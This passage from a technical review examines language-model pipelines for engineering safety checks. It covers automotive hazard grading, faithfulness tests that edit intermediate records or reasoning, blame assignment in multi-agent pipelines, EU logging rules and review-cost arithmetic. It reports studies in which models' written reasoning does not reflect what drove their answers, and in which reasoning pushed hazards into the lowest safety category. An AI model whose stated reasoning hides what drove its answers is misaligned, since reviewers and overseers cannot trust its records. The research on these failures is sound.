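| Full system | 47.2% | 0.385 |
| Without marking results as corroborative or advisory | 42.6% | 0.367 |
| Without control over measurement requests | 40.0% | 0.334 |
| Without either | 36.3% | 0.305 |

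The controls helped, although even the full system was wrong more than half the time on this dataset. It's less clear why marking the results helped. If the marks work as intended, corroborative results should name the true class more often than advisory ones. The researchers checked this on cases that had both kinds:

| Dataset | Corroborative results right | Advisory results right |
|---|---|---|
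| University of Ottawa bearings | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| MCC5 motors | 55.6% | 34.3% |
| Paderborn bearings | 48.1% | 47.9% |

The marks were informative for the Ottawa bearings and the motors but made almost no difference for the Paderborn bearings, the only dataset on which the researchers removed them. The 4.6-point loss on the Paderborn bearings must therefore have another cause, such as the change in procedure or chance.

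The study doesn't test a single-prompt classifier with the same references and measurements, so it can't show that the whole system beats a single prompt. A simple vote over the labels available before the Judge's investigation scored 2.4 to 9.5 macro-F1 points lower than the full system on all three public datasets, which suggests that the investigation helps. The system takes about 27 minutes per case, so Nguyen and colleagues intend it for difficult diagnoses, not for continuous monitoring.

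### Judgements that feed a fixed table

In the diagnosis systems, the model judges evidence that tools have already measured. In automotive hazard analysis, experts make several judgements first, and a table then gives the result.

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Early in development, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and grade three things. A report on automated lane centering for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reproduces the grades:

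| Grade | Severity (S): how badly could people be hurt? | Exposure (E): how likely is the situation? | Controllability (C): could people avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
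| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A table then gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the later safety requirements are. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. A rating of QM, for "quality management", is below A and means that the standard requires no safety measures beyond normal quality control.

The table has 36 entries for grades of 1 and above, and a simple sum reproduces all of them:

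| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

An error of one grade in any of the three judgements moves the result by one level, unless the sum stays at 6 or below. Suppose a car can accelerate by itself in a rare situation in which a pedestrian is close ahead. The engineers grade severity as S3 because the pedestrian could die, exposure as E2 because the situation is unlikely, and controllability as C2 because most drivers would brake in time. The sum is 7, so the result is ASIL A. If a language model gets severity and exposure right but grades controllability as C1, the sum is 6 and the result is QM, which removes the hazard from the standard's safety requirements even though the lookup is correct.

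Errors can also cancel out. If the model chooses S2 and C3 for the same case, the sum is 7 again and the level is right, even though two of the three grades are wrong.

Controllability is hard to grade because it depends on what people will do. In the NHTSA report, a lane-centering system that steers too little gets ASIL B if the car's design keeps the driver engaged, and ASIL D if the driver may be distracted. The analysts cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to look back at the road. A car at 108 km/h travels 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and 300 metres in 10 seconds.

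### How well do models grade the risks?

Researchers have proposed language-model pipelines for this work since at least *Aegis* (2024), which divided functional-safety tasks, including hazard analysis, among agents with different roles. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate the underlying judgements are. They collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force or torque. Certified safety engineers had written the original analyses. Two engineers reviewed each case, agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and passed the remaining disagreements to a senior colleague.

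Nine models received a structured description of each test case, with details such as the road, the weather and the speeds, plus three similar cases with their answers. The models graded severity, exposure and controllability, and code looked up the level. These are the best macro-F1 scores:

| Output | Best language model | Simple hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
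| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.5 scored best on everything except exposure, where Qwen3.5-397B did better. The best ASIL score was very low. If half the cases were QM and the rest spread over levels A to C, a program that always answered QM would score about 0.17.

The rules use only a few fields. For example, they rate controllability C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a safe distance, and C0 otherwise. They still beat 13 of the 18 model-prompt combinations on controllability and 5 of the 18 on the final level.

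One published error involves a car slowing down at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated the scenario S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model's severity and exposure ratings matched theirs, but it rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D. At that speed, the car needs about three seconds to cover 33 metres, so the driver has a realistic chance to react. The error is on the cautious side and would lead to unnecessary safety work.

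The models also had to describe the hazard in words. They nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' account of the event was only 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to missing context, such as a slope or the distance to the next vehicle. The models may have left out some of these details because they weren't given them. In the example Wu and colleagues published, the experts' account includes a downhill road, but the printed summary of the scenario doesn't.

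### Written reasoning made the dangerous errors more common

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the same examples but told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Macro-F1 fell for all nine models on severity and controllability, and for seven of them on the final level. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.261 to 0.122.

The direction of the errors is more worrying. Pooled over the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly placed in QM rose:

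| Cases | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All ASIL A, B and C cases | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| ASIL C cases, the most hazardous in the set | 10.8% | 39.2% |

Accuracy alone would have hidden this because QM is a very common label in SAFARI, so a prompt that pushes answers towards QM also produces more correct labels. Accuracy on the final level rose for at least six of the nine models, including Qwen3.5-122B, where it went from 23.7% to 53.3%. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have chosen written reasoning for most of these models without noticing that many more hazards were being placed in the lowest category.

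Written reasoning did help with one output, the estimate of how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. Eight of the nine models made smaller errors on average when they reasoned in writing. That estimate is closer to a calculation, with speeds and distances as inputs, whereas the grades depend on how experts interpret terms such as "normally controllable", and plausible reasoning can easily lead to a different interpretation. The results don't establish why this happens, or whether the written reasons determined the grades.

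### What SAFARI shows about pipelines

SAFARI compared two prompts. With both, the model graded severity, exposure and controllability, and code used the grades to look up the level. The results therefore don't show whether using a separate call for each grade would do better, or whether having the model choose the level directly would do worse. The cases also cover only one kind of malfunction, so accuracy on other hazards could differ.

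The results show the limits of using code for the final step. In LLM-ADAM, a person could check the intermediate values against the file and manual they came from. In hazard analysis, the intermediate values are judgements, and no document contains the right controllability grade for a new situation. The table applies the standard correctly to any grades it is given, so a wrong grade produces a wrong level with no sign of an error.

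Dividing the task into more calls wouldn't remove this difficulty, but a pipeline could give the model better information for each grade. Code could calculate how many seconds the driver has and compare the stopping distance with the distance to the pedestrian. In the crossing example, a driver who brakes after one second at 7 m/s² would normally stop within about 20 metres, well short of the 33 available, though unwanted drive force would lengthen that distance. Kim did something similar by adding expected fault frequencies, which helped models keep their right answers. Wu and colleagues didn't test supplying such figures, and anyone who does should check both kinds of error, given the results on the XJTU-SY bearings. For now, an engineer reviewing such an analysis should start with the controllability grade, where the models were least accurate.

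## Can a reviewer find the error from the intermediate records?

A reviewer can trace a wrong label to a step only if that step's output helped determine the label. In the automotive hazard analysis by Wu and colleagues, code uses three grades to look up the safety level, so a wrong grade goes directly into the lookup. In LLM-ADAM, a language model reads the deviation table and then writes a label, but the label doesn't have to follow from the table. Both systems keep an intermediate record, but an error in LLM-ADAM's table may not have affected the label.

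### Records that the next step must use

| Stored output | What receives it | Must the receiver use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, exposure and controllability grades (hazard analysis) | Lookup table in code | Yes |
| Extracted values (LLM-ADAM) | Code that calculates deviations | Yes |
| Deviation table (LLM-ADAM) | Language model that judges | No |
| Diagnosis (Onnes) | Language models that propose an action and give the verdict | No |
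| Judge's rationale (LLM-ADAM) | Nothing | – |

The rationale is an explanation the model writes alongside its label. It may describe how the model reached the label, or it may only be a plausible justification. Researchers call an explanation or record "faithful" if it reflects what produced the label.

Agreement between a record and a label doesn't prove that the model used the record to choose the label. Suppose LLM-ADAM's table shows a nozzle 10 °C too cold and the judge answers "under-extrusion". The stored output looks the same whether the judge used that row or recognised the fault from the G-code alone.

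An intervention test can show whether a step relies on a value in the record. The tester changes the value, leaves everything else alone and runs the step again. If the new value implies a different label and the label stays the same, the step wasn't relying on that value. The tester also has to repeat the unedited run, because a model's answers can vary by chance.

### Editing the reasoning of an early Claude model

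Splitting a task produced good results on such tests in 2023. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used 1,200 multiple-choice questions to test a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The model either reasoned freely, answered a series of sub-questions within one call, or answered each sub-question in a separate call that didn't include the original question.

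The researchers then inserted errors into the written reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. In another test, they put a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after errors were inserted | Accuracy lost to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
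| Sub-questions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Writing sub-questions made the model depend more on its reasoning, even within one call. Only separate calls protected the model from the cue, because the calls that answered the sub-questions didn't include the cue. In a print-file pipeline, an operator's note such as "this file printed fine yesterday" couldn't influence an extractor that receives only the file.

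Even with separate calls, about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same despite the inserted errors. Some of those errors may not have affected the correct answer. But the final call still included the original question, so the model could also have answered it without using the sub-answers.

### Editing a checklist, a query or a trace

A tester can know what the label should become after an edit only if the task has a fixed rule that turns the record into the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four such tasks. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false and adding up the points. If the items are worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points and the model marks only the first three true, the grade is 7. If the researchers then change the second item to false, the grade should become 5.

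They calculated two scores, where C is the rule, m the model's record and y its answer, and an asterisk marks the values after the edit:

- consistency = share of cases in which y = C(m)
- strong faithfulness = share of cases in which y = C(m) and also y\* = C(m\*)

The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, with built-in reasoning switched off for the Qwen 3 family. The two largest had these scores, with consistency before the arrow and strong faithfulness after it:

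| Task | Record | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 70% → 64% | 83% → 70% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 81% → 59% | 45% → 10% |
| Checking statements about tables | Database query | 47% → 35% | 66% → 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of the variables | 60% → 43% | 74% → 16% |

Qwen3-235B's program traces usually matched its answers, but when a trace was edited, the answer rarely changed to match. The model could see the program and its input, and Somov and colleagues suspect that capable models calculated the output directly from those. A model has less opportunity to skip the intermediate steps in grading, because the grade depends on the rubric's particular points.

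The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. An engineer who corrects a wrong temperature in the record and reruns the judge therefore can't count on getting the right label.

Telling the models to trust the record had mixed effects. The strongest prompt, which called the record "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", raised Qwen3-8B's strong faithfulness from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on checking claims. Training the same model to follow edited records raised its strong faithfulness on grading to 73%. On claims, the training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left strong faithfulness around 30%, so a model can become much more accurate without depending more on its record.

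Having code apply the rule worked far better. The model only had to pass the record to a tool, which returned the answer. The gap between the two scores fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. The smallest models still had trouble copying the rubric into the tool call, and the gap for Gemma-2 2B was 26 points.

This supports using code for the step after the record wherever a fixed rule exists, as in the hazard table, but LLM-ADAM's judge has no such rule.

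### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

A single-prompt classifier can also leave something to review, if it writes out its reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of that reasoning reveals which steps mattered. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

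- importance = P(same answer with the step) − P(same answer without the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about having made a mistake somewhere. One had no effect, while the other led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Someone reading only the text would have had little reason to treat the two remarks differently.

Language-model judges also struggled to identify the important steps. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. Judges trained for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but were far below it when the answer was right. This is mildly encouraging for someone investigating a known failure, but less so for someone deciding whether to accept a label, who doesn't yet know whether it is right.

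In wrong answers, the step that most often changed the outcome was the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suspect that a model with its thinking mode off often makes up a wrong answer at the end. If so, a reviewer could check every earlier step without finding the mistake.

Steps with a large effect were relatively rare. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was already likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with thinking mode off. This means that no particular sentence in the stored text was essential. The reasoning could still have been useful, because the model wrote new reasoning each time it restarted.

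These results come from small Qwen3 models, mainly on mathematics, and the judges were language models instead of people. Du and colleagues cite similar evidence from tests of other models, which often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but they also cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. As described earlier, GPT-5.5 got better at multiplication after reading meaningless filler text, which also suggests that some of a model's work doesn't appear in what it writes.

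### When the judge can see the original file

Re-grounding makes the record harder to interpret because the later step can reach the answer without it. However, it can also improve accuracy. Bu and colleagues found gains of as much as 40 points in mathematics.

Does the later step then ignore the record? In a separate study of faults in pipelines, Bu and colleagues planted a false calculation and a wrong answer in the output of the first step. All three later steps could see the original problem. The researchers also tried replacing the message with filler of the same length that contained no digits. The share of the 120 problems that each model solved, worked out from the reported ratios and differences, was:

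| Model | Correct message | Faulty message | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 60.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The planted fault in the message lowered three models' scores by 23 to 27 points, even though the later steps could have checked it against the problem, so these models were clearly still using the message. Phi-4 scored as well with filler as with a correct message, so the message could only lower its score. Llama-3.1-8B's score barely depended on the message.

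Re-grounding therefore doesn't always make a record irrelevant, so a developer has to test the model in question. The effect may be a different size for a print file, because a forced wrong answer is more intrusive than a wrong temperature in a table. The prompts also still told the later steps that they didn't have the original problem, which may have encouraged them to rely on the message.

A safety classifier can be right to ignore the intermediate record. If the extractor writes 205 °C and the file has 235 °C, a judge that detects the conflict and uses 235 °C may give the correct label. But the stored table still contains 205 °C, so a reviewer who relies on the table will misunderstand how the label was decided.

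### What LLM-ADAM would have to test

Eslaminia and colleagues expect users to be able to trace a wrong label to the faulty step, but they report no intervention test or test in which people tried to trace an error. They measured the accuracy of the extracted values. They did not measure the accuracy of the ranges, because early inspection suggested that all three models read the manuals reasonably well. They also report no scores for the judge's rationales or citations.

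The missing test would be simple to run. A researcher could take files with a normal extrusion multiplier of 1.0, change the extracted value to 1.45, recalculate the deviation table and call the judge twice:

- If the label changes to over-extrusion both with and without the G-code, the table has a strong influence on the decision.
- If it changes only without the G-code, the judge gives priority to the original file.
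- If it changes in neither case, the judge is probably relying on other settings.

No fixed rule connects the table to the label, so the edits would have to be large enough for an engineer to be confident of the result. The test should also include edits that shouldn't change the label, such as a small change within the permitted range.

LLM-ADAM's judge also lists the deviations it used. To check that list, a researcher could remove the listed rows and see whether the label changes, then do the same with the unlisted rows. If removing the unlisted rows changes the label more often, the list is misleading.

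A developer could also train the model so that its record and answer agree. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) used this approach to train small models to refuse harmful requests. The models first write a short plan that names the threat and commits to answering, refusing or deflecting. During training, a safe answer with a correct plan earned 2 points, a safe answer with a wrong plan lost half a point, and an unsafe answer after a correct plan lost 2 points.

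With Qwen2.5-3B, this training cut successful attacks from 24.0% to 11.6% and unnecessary refusals from 11.0% to 2.0%. When the model is in use, code can also compare the answer with the plan and replace an answer that breaks the plan's commitment. In engineering, a similar check could send a file for review if the judge outputs "over-extrusion" when no row of the table supports it. But such a check only shows that the answer agrees with the intermediate record, and agreement is the weaker of the two scores in the tests by Somov and colleagues.

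### Locating the faulty step

When the record did determine the label, the reviewer still has to find what is wrong with it. Running the pipeline again with one correction at a time can fail if there are two errors. Suppose the extractor read 205 °C instead of 235 °C, and the reference step returned 200 to 240 °C instead of 190 to 220 °C:

| Correction | Value | Range | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
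| None | 205 °C | 200–240 °C | 0 |
| Value only | 235 °C | 200–240 °C | 0 |
| Range only | 205 °C | 190–220 °C | 0 |
| Both | 235 °C | 190–220 °C | 15 °C |

Correcting either error alone doesn't change the result, so a reviewer who tests the corrections separately could wrongly conclude that both steps are correct. Comparing the value with the file and the range with the manual would reveal both errors. For this kind of mistake, a stored record that cites its sources is more useful than the ability to rerun a step.

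Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, automated the assignment of blame. A Planner, an Executor and a Critic each answered the same multiple-choice question, and the later roles could see the earlier answers. The study used 673 questions and eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model. For each wrong final answer, code assigned the error like this:

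1. If the Executor's answer was right and the Critic's was wrong, blame the Critic.
2. If the Planner's answer was right and the Executor's was wrong, blame the Executor.
3. Otherwise, blame the Planner.

Barrak also counted repairs, in which a role replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and harms, in which it did the reverse. The Claude model was the best Executor, with a repair rate of 10.0% and a harm rate of 0.25%. As Critic, it had a harm rate of 1.9%, the highest of any model in either role.

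Barrak concludes that most lasting failures start with the Planner. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o introduced an error in 40% of cases as Planner, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7%. This conclusion follows partly from the attribution rule, which counts any uncorrected wrong first answer as the Planner's failure, even though two later roles also had the chance to correct it.

This method needs the correct answers, which Barrak acknowledges are not always available in practice. It also works only because every role answers the same question. The steps in LLM-ADAM instead produce a list of settings, a set of ranges, a table and a label. An evaluator would need a separate reference for each output except the table, which anyone can recalculate. In Barrak's study, no human reviewers tried to locate errors.

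Finding the faulty step is much harder without an answer key. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems with several language-model agents and had people mark where each failure began. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better than those of early 2025, and a fixed pipeline with four steps has fewer places where an error could begin than a long conversation between agents.

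### A reviewer needs the original case

Bu and colleagues also added a language-model inspector to their faulty mathematics pipelines. One version received only the messages between steps, and the other also received the original problem. Including the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points. On the two Qwen models, the inspector that received only the messages didn't change the outcome of any problem.

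That inspector also lowered accuracy in pipelines with no fault, by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 points on Llama-3.1-8B. A human reviewer would lack the same information. A table that lists "205 °C, range 190 to 220 °C, deviation zero" is coherent, and the reviewer could discover that 205 is wrong only by checking the file.

Records can also hide how uncertain a step was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "interface collapse", in which different states of uncertainty lead to the same output. An extractor might rate 205 °C as almost certain in one file and as only slightly more likely than 235 °C in another. If it stores only the chosen value, the two records are identical, and the reviewer can't tell which to check first.

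LLM-ADAM's judge returns a confidence for the label, but the description of its extractor mentions none for individual values. Adding a confidence or a second candidate for each value would help only if low-confidence values are wrong more often, which a developer can check on files with known values.

### Logs and vetoes in Onnes

The refrigerator system by Narisetty and colleagues stores each role's name, a summary of its prompt, its reply and its response time, so an investigator can see which role failed.

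The logs were useful in one example, a simulated 24-hour run in which the Sentinel raised 11 false alarms before a helium leak began. The logs showed that it had misclassified ordinary noise as a fault, mainly in the two noisiest channels and usually with low or medium confidence. Ignoring low-confidence alarms would have reduced the false alarms from 11 to 6 without delaying detection. Accepting only high-confidence alarms would have left one false alarm but increased the detection time from 29.5 to 59.5 minutes.

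The people who found the error had built the system and knew when the leak started. The useful parts of the record were the list of suspicious channels and the confidence level, and a single model call could return both. The example therefore supports keeping structured records more than it supports splitting the task into five roles.

In the run without worked examples, the Guardian returned a readable verdict on the proposed action in 185 of 200 cases and vetoed 14 of those actions, or 7.6%. Narisetty and colleagues take this as evidence that the Guardian doesn't approve everything. It doesn't show that the vetoes were right, because nobody recorded which actions were dangerous. If 20 of the 185 actions were dangerous, the Guardian could have vetoed 14 of them, or it could have vetoed 14 harmless actions and let all 20 dangerous ones through.

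The other 15 cases also need attention, because a pipeline has to treat an unreadable verdict as a refusal or pass it to a person. Code that only looks for a veto would let the action proceed.

When the examples and voting made the diagnosis almost perfect, the Guardian vetoed 17 of 189 actions (9.0%). If it had mainly been blocking actions that resulted from wrong diagnoses, its veto rate should have fallen. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that vetoes compensate for misdiagnosis.

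The prompts help explain why. The Guardian receives only the proposed action, without the sensor readings or the diagnosis. It can reject an obviously dangerous command, but it can't detect that a reasonable treatment for a blockage is wrong when the refrigerator actually has a leak. The Supervisor, which gives the final verdict, receives the other roles' answers but no readings. Neither role can check the diagnosis against the readings, much like the inspector that received only messages.

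Narisetty and colleagues recommend tying the Guardian to fixed limits in code, such as a maximum magnet current read directly from the sensors. These limits would replace the language model's opinion with a check that the system must obey, and the model would only explain a veto.

### Do intermediate steps help people catch mistakes?

No one appears to have published an experiment in which engineers looked for errors in such a pipeline with and without its intermediate records. The closest evidence, from studies of explanations on other tasks, is mixed.

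Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations to the system's advice didn't improve the combined performance, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. A neat table with a confidently worded rationale could lead a tired inspector to the same over-reliance.

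In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze alone.

A record such as "nozzle 235 °C, line 12; range 190 to 220 °C, page 3" is promising because an engineer can check it in under a minute. A controllability grade, or a paragraph on why the cooling "appears adequate", takes almost as much work to check as the original file.

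Neither study used engineers or tested a pipeline's records. A direct test would give engineers a mix of right and wrong labels, each with the original file, and add the intermediate records for half of them. It should measure how many errors they find, how many correct labels they reject, and how long they take. Asking only whether the records seem helpful would not detect over-reliance.

### What European rules require

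The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risky situations and support monitoring, and providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act also requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, and who are made aware of the tendency to rely too much on it.

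These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A checker for hobby print files would probably not count as high-risk, but one used as a safety component in critical infrastructure could.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, comes closer to requiring intermediate records. Machines whose control systems have self-evolving behaviour and work with some autonomy must record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for one year so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity if an authority requests it and gives reasons. The requirement probably wouldn't cover a fixed program that checks print files before they reach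 the machine.

Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires a pipeline. A single call that logs its input, model version, output and any human override could meet much of the AI Act's record-keeping duty. A pipeline makes it easier to store data on how a decision developed, which better fits the Machinery Regulation's wording. But neither law requires an intervention test, so a manufacturer could keep a complete log of a deviation table that the judge did not use.

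## When are the extra steps worth their cost?

Extra steps are worthwhile when the errors they prevent would cost more than the calls, upkeep and reviews they add. The calls are the easiest to measure. In the refrigerator study, five calls took about 88 seconds per case, compared with 18 seconds for a single call. In a safety check, however, the time people spend on false alarms can easily cost more than the calls, and that time depends heavily on how rare defects are.

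### The expected cost of one case

Suppose a classifier checks every case, a person reviews each case it flags, and the accepted cases go ahead. The average cost per case is:

- expected cost = S + R × [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f] + b × m × M + (1 − b) × f × F

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Base rate: the share of cases that are defective |
| m | Missed-defect rate: the share of defective cases that the classifier accepts |
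| f | False-alarm rate: the share of acceptable cases that it flags |
| S | Cost of running the system on one case |
| R | Cost of one review |
| M | Extra cost of a defect that gets through, compared with one that a review catches |
| F | Cost of a false alarm on top of the review, such as a delayed order |

The expression in square brackets is the share of cases that need review. The formula assumes that reviewers always reach the right answer, which is too optimistic, as later examples show. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples set F to zero and leave out S at first.

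### Fewer than one real alarm in ten

In screening, the best LLM-ADAM pipeline accepted half of the good files and rarely mislabelled a defective one. Assume that it catches every defect, flags half of the good files, and works in a shop where 5% of files are defective. For 1,000 files:

- defective files: 50, all flagged
- good files: 950, of which 475 are flagged
- share of alarms that are real: 50 / (50 + 475) = 9.5%

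In the test corpus, 80% of the files were defective. With that mix, the same error rates would give 800 real alarms and 100 false ones, so 89% of the alarms would be real.

The 9.5% is uncertain because the false-alarm rate used to calculate it comes from only eight good files. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 21% to 79%, which gives a range of 6% to 20% for the share of alarms that are real.

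Other fields have the same problem. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026) chose a detector using 202 images, 172 of them defective. On those images, 171 of its 173 alarms were real. With the same error rates, only about 57% of its alarms would be real on their other test set, where 8% of the images are defective. Computer security is an extreme case. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

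### When a missed defect costs 10 or 1,000 reviews

To compare the pipeline with a single prompt, we need the prompt's error rates. The single prompt in the LLM-ADAM test accepted even fewer good files than the best pipeline, so it had no advantage to weigh against its errors. To illustrate a trade-off, we can instead use invented rates for a more lenient prompt that misses 20% of defects but flags only 10% of good files.

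The last two columns give the total cost for 1,000 files, counted in reviews:

| Design | Reviews | Missed defects | Cost if M = 10 reviews | Cost if M = 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every file | 0 | 50 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Single prompt | 135 | 10 | 235 | 10,135 |
| Pipeline | 525 | 0 | 525 | 525 |
| Review every file | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a missed defect costs as much as 10 reviews, the single prompt is the cheapest option, and the pipeline is slightly worse than no check. If a missed defect costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the pipeline is much cheaper than the single prompt.

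The break-even point is the value of M at which both cost the same. The pipeline needs 390 more reviews and prevents 10 more missed defects, so M = 390 / 10 = 39 reviews. This figure changes greatly with the base rate:

| Share of files that are defective | Break-even cost of a missed defect |
|---|---|
| 80% (test corpus) | 1.5 reviews |
| 5% | 39 reviews |
| 0.1% | about 2,000 reviews |

A developer who calculated the break-even point from the test corpus would therefore choose the pipeline far too readily.

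Running costs matter less in this example. At a base rate of 5%, the pipeline prevents one more missed defect per 100 files, so each extra cent per file raises the break-even point by one dollar. Faster reviews would have a larger effect. If the pipeline's table of values and ranges halved the time per review, the break-even point would fall from 39 reviews to about 13, but Eslaminia and colleagues didn't measure review times.

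If one missed defect counts as much as 1,000 reviews, the case for the pipeline depends heavily on the assumption that it catches every defect. If it missed just 1% of them, reviewing every file by hand would be slightly better. Even if the pipeline caught all 160 defective files in the full test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough to favor the pipeline, it would have to catch every defect in about 315 defective files.

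### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

The pipeline also costs money before it checks its first file:

| Cost | When someone has to pay it |
|---|---|
| Schema, unit conversions and comparison code | Once per kind of machine program |
| Finding the manuals and checking the ranges | Once per combination of printer and plastic, and after changes to the documents |
| Interpretation, labelled examples and checking program, as in ARCHER | Once per rule, and after changes to the rule |
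| Test cases with known labels | Once to build; a new run after each change of model or prompt |
| Extraction and judgement calls | Every case |
| Review | Every flagged case |
| Audit of accepted cases | A regular sample |

A single prompt also needs test cases, and perhaps the manuals, so the comparison should count only the pipeline's extra costs. Eslaminia and colleagues expect the call to the judge to be the largest cost per file at scale. The one-off cost of ARCHER's building-code programs includes the experts' time as well as the model calls.

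To find how many cases it takes to recover the fixed costs, divide them by the saving per case. Suppose the extra work of building and maintaining the pipeline takes 300 hours and a review takes five minutes, so the work costs as much as 3,600 reviews. With the error rates above:

| Cost of a missed defect | Saving per file | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 reviews | 0.01 reviews | 360,000 |
| 100 reviews | 0.61 reviews | about 5,900 |
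| 1,000 reviews | 9.61 reviews | about 375 |

The same calculation applies to each new machine. If adding a printer takes 20 hours and missing a defect is as bad as doing 100 reviews, the printer has to process about 390 files to justify the work. A university workshop with one unusual printer may never process that many.

The upkeep of extra steps is easy to underestimate. Circuit-board factories use cameras to flag suspicious solder joints, and a person checks each one. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) used a dataset in which about 99% of these flags were false alarms. They trained conventional classifiers to clear false alarms automatically, aiming to remove at least 40% of them while letting through at most 1% of the real defects.

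Two models met the target on average in a standard test with randomly chosen cases. On later production data, both missed the target from the first period onward. They still removed 40 to 78% of the false alarms, but they let through 5 to 15% of the defects.

Of 1,000 alarms, about 990 are false and 10 are real. A filter that just meets the target saves 396 reviews and lets through 0.1 defects on average, so it is worth using as long as missing one defect is less bad than doing 3,960 extra reviews. In the first later period, one of the models removed 67.5% of the false alarms and missed 7.3% of the defects. At those rates, it would save about 668 reviews but let through 0.73 defects, which lowers the break-even point to about 915 reviews per missed defect.

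Pfab and Rothering also point out that the filter saves money by ending the reviews that would reveal its errors. A factory therefore has to keep paying people to check a sample of the alarms the filter clears.

### Letting a cheap check settle the clear cases

A developer doesn't have to run the full pipeline on every case. In staged use, a cheap check settles the clear cases and forwards the rest to the pipeline or a person. If the cheap check costs c₁ per case, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check forwards a share p of the cases, then:

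- average running cost = c₁ + p × c₂
- p = b(1 − m₁) + (1 − b)f₁

Here m₁ and f₁ are the cheap check's missed-defect and false-alarm rates. Staging saves money only if c₁ is less than (1 − p) × c₂.

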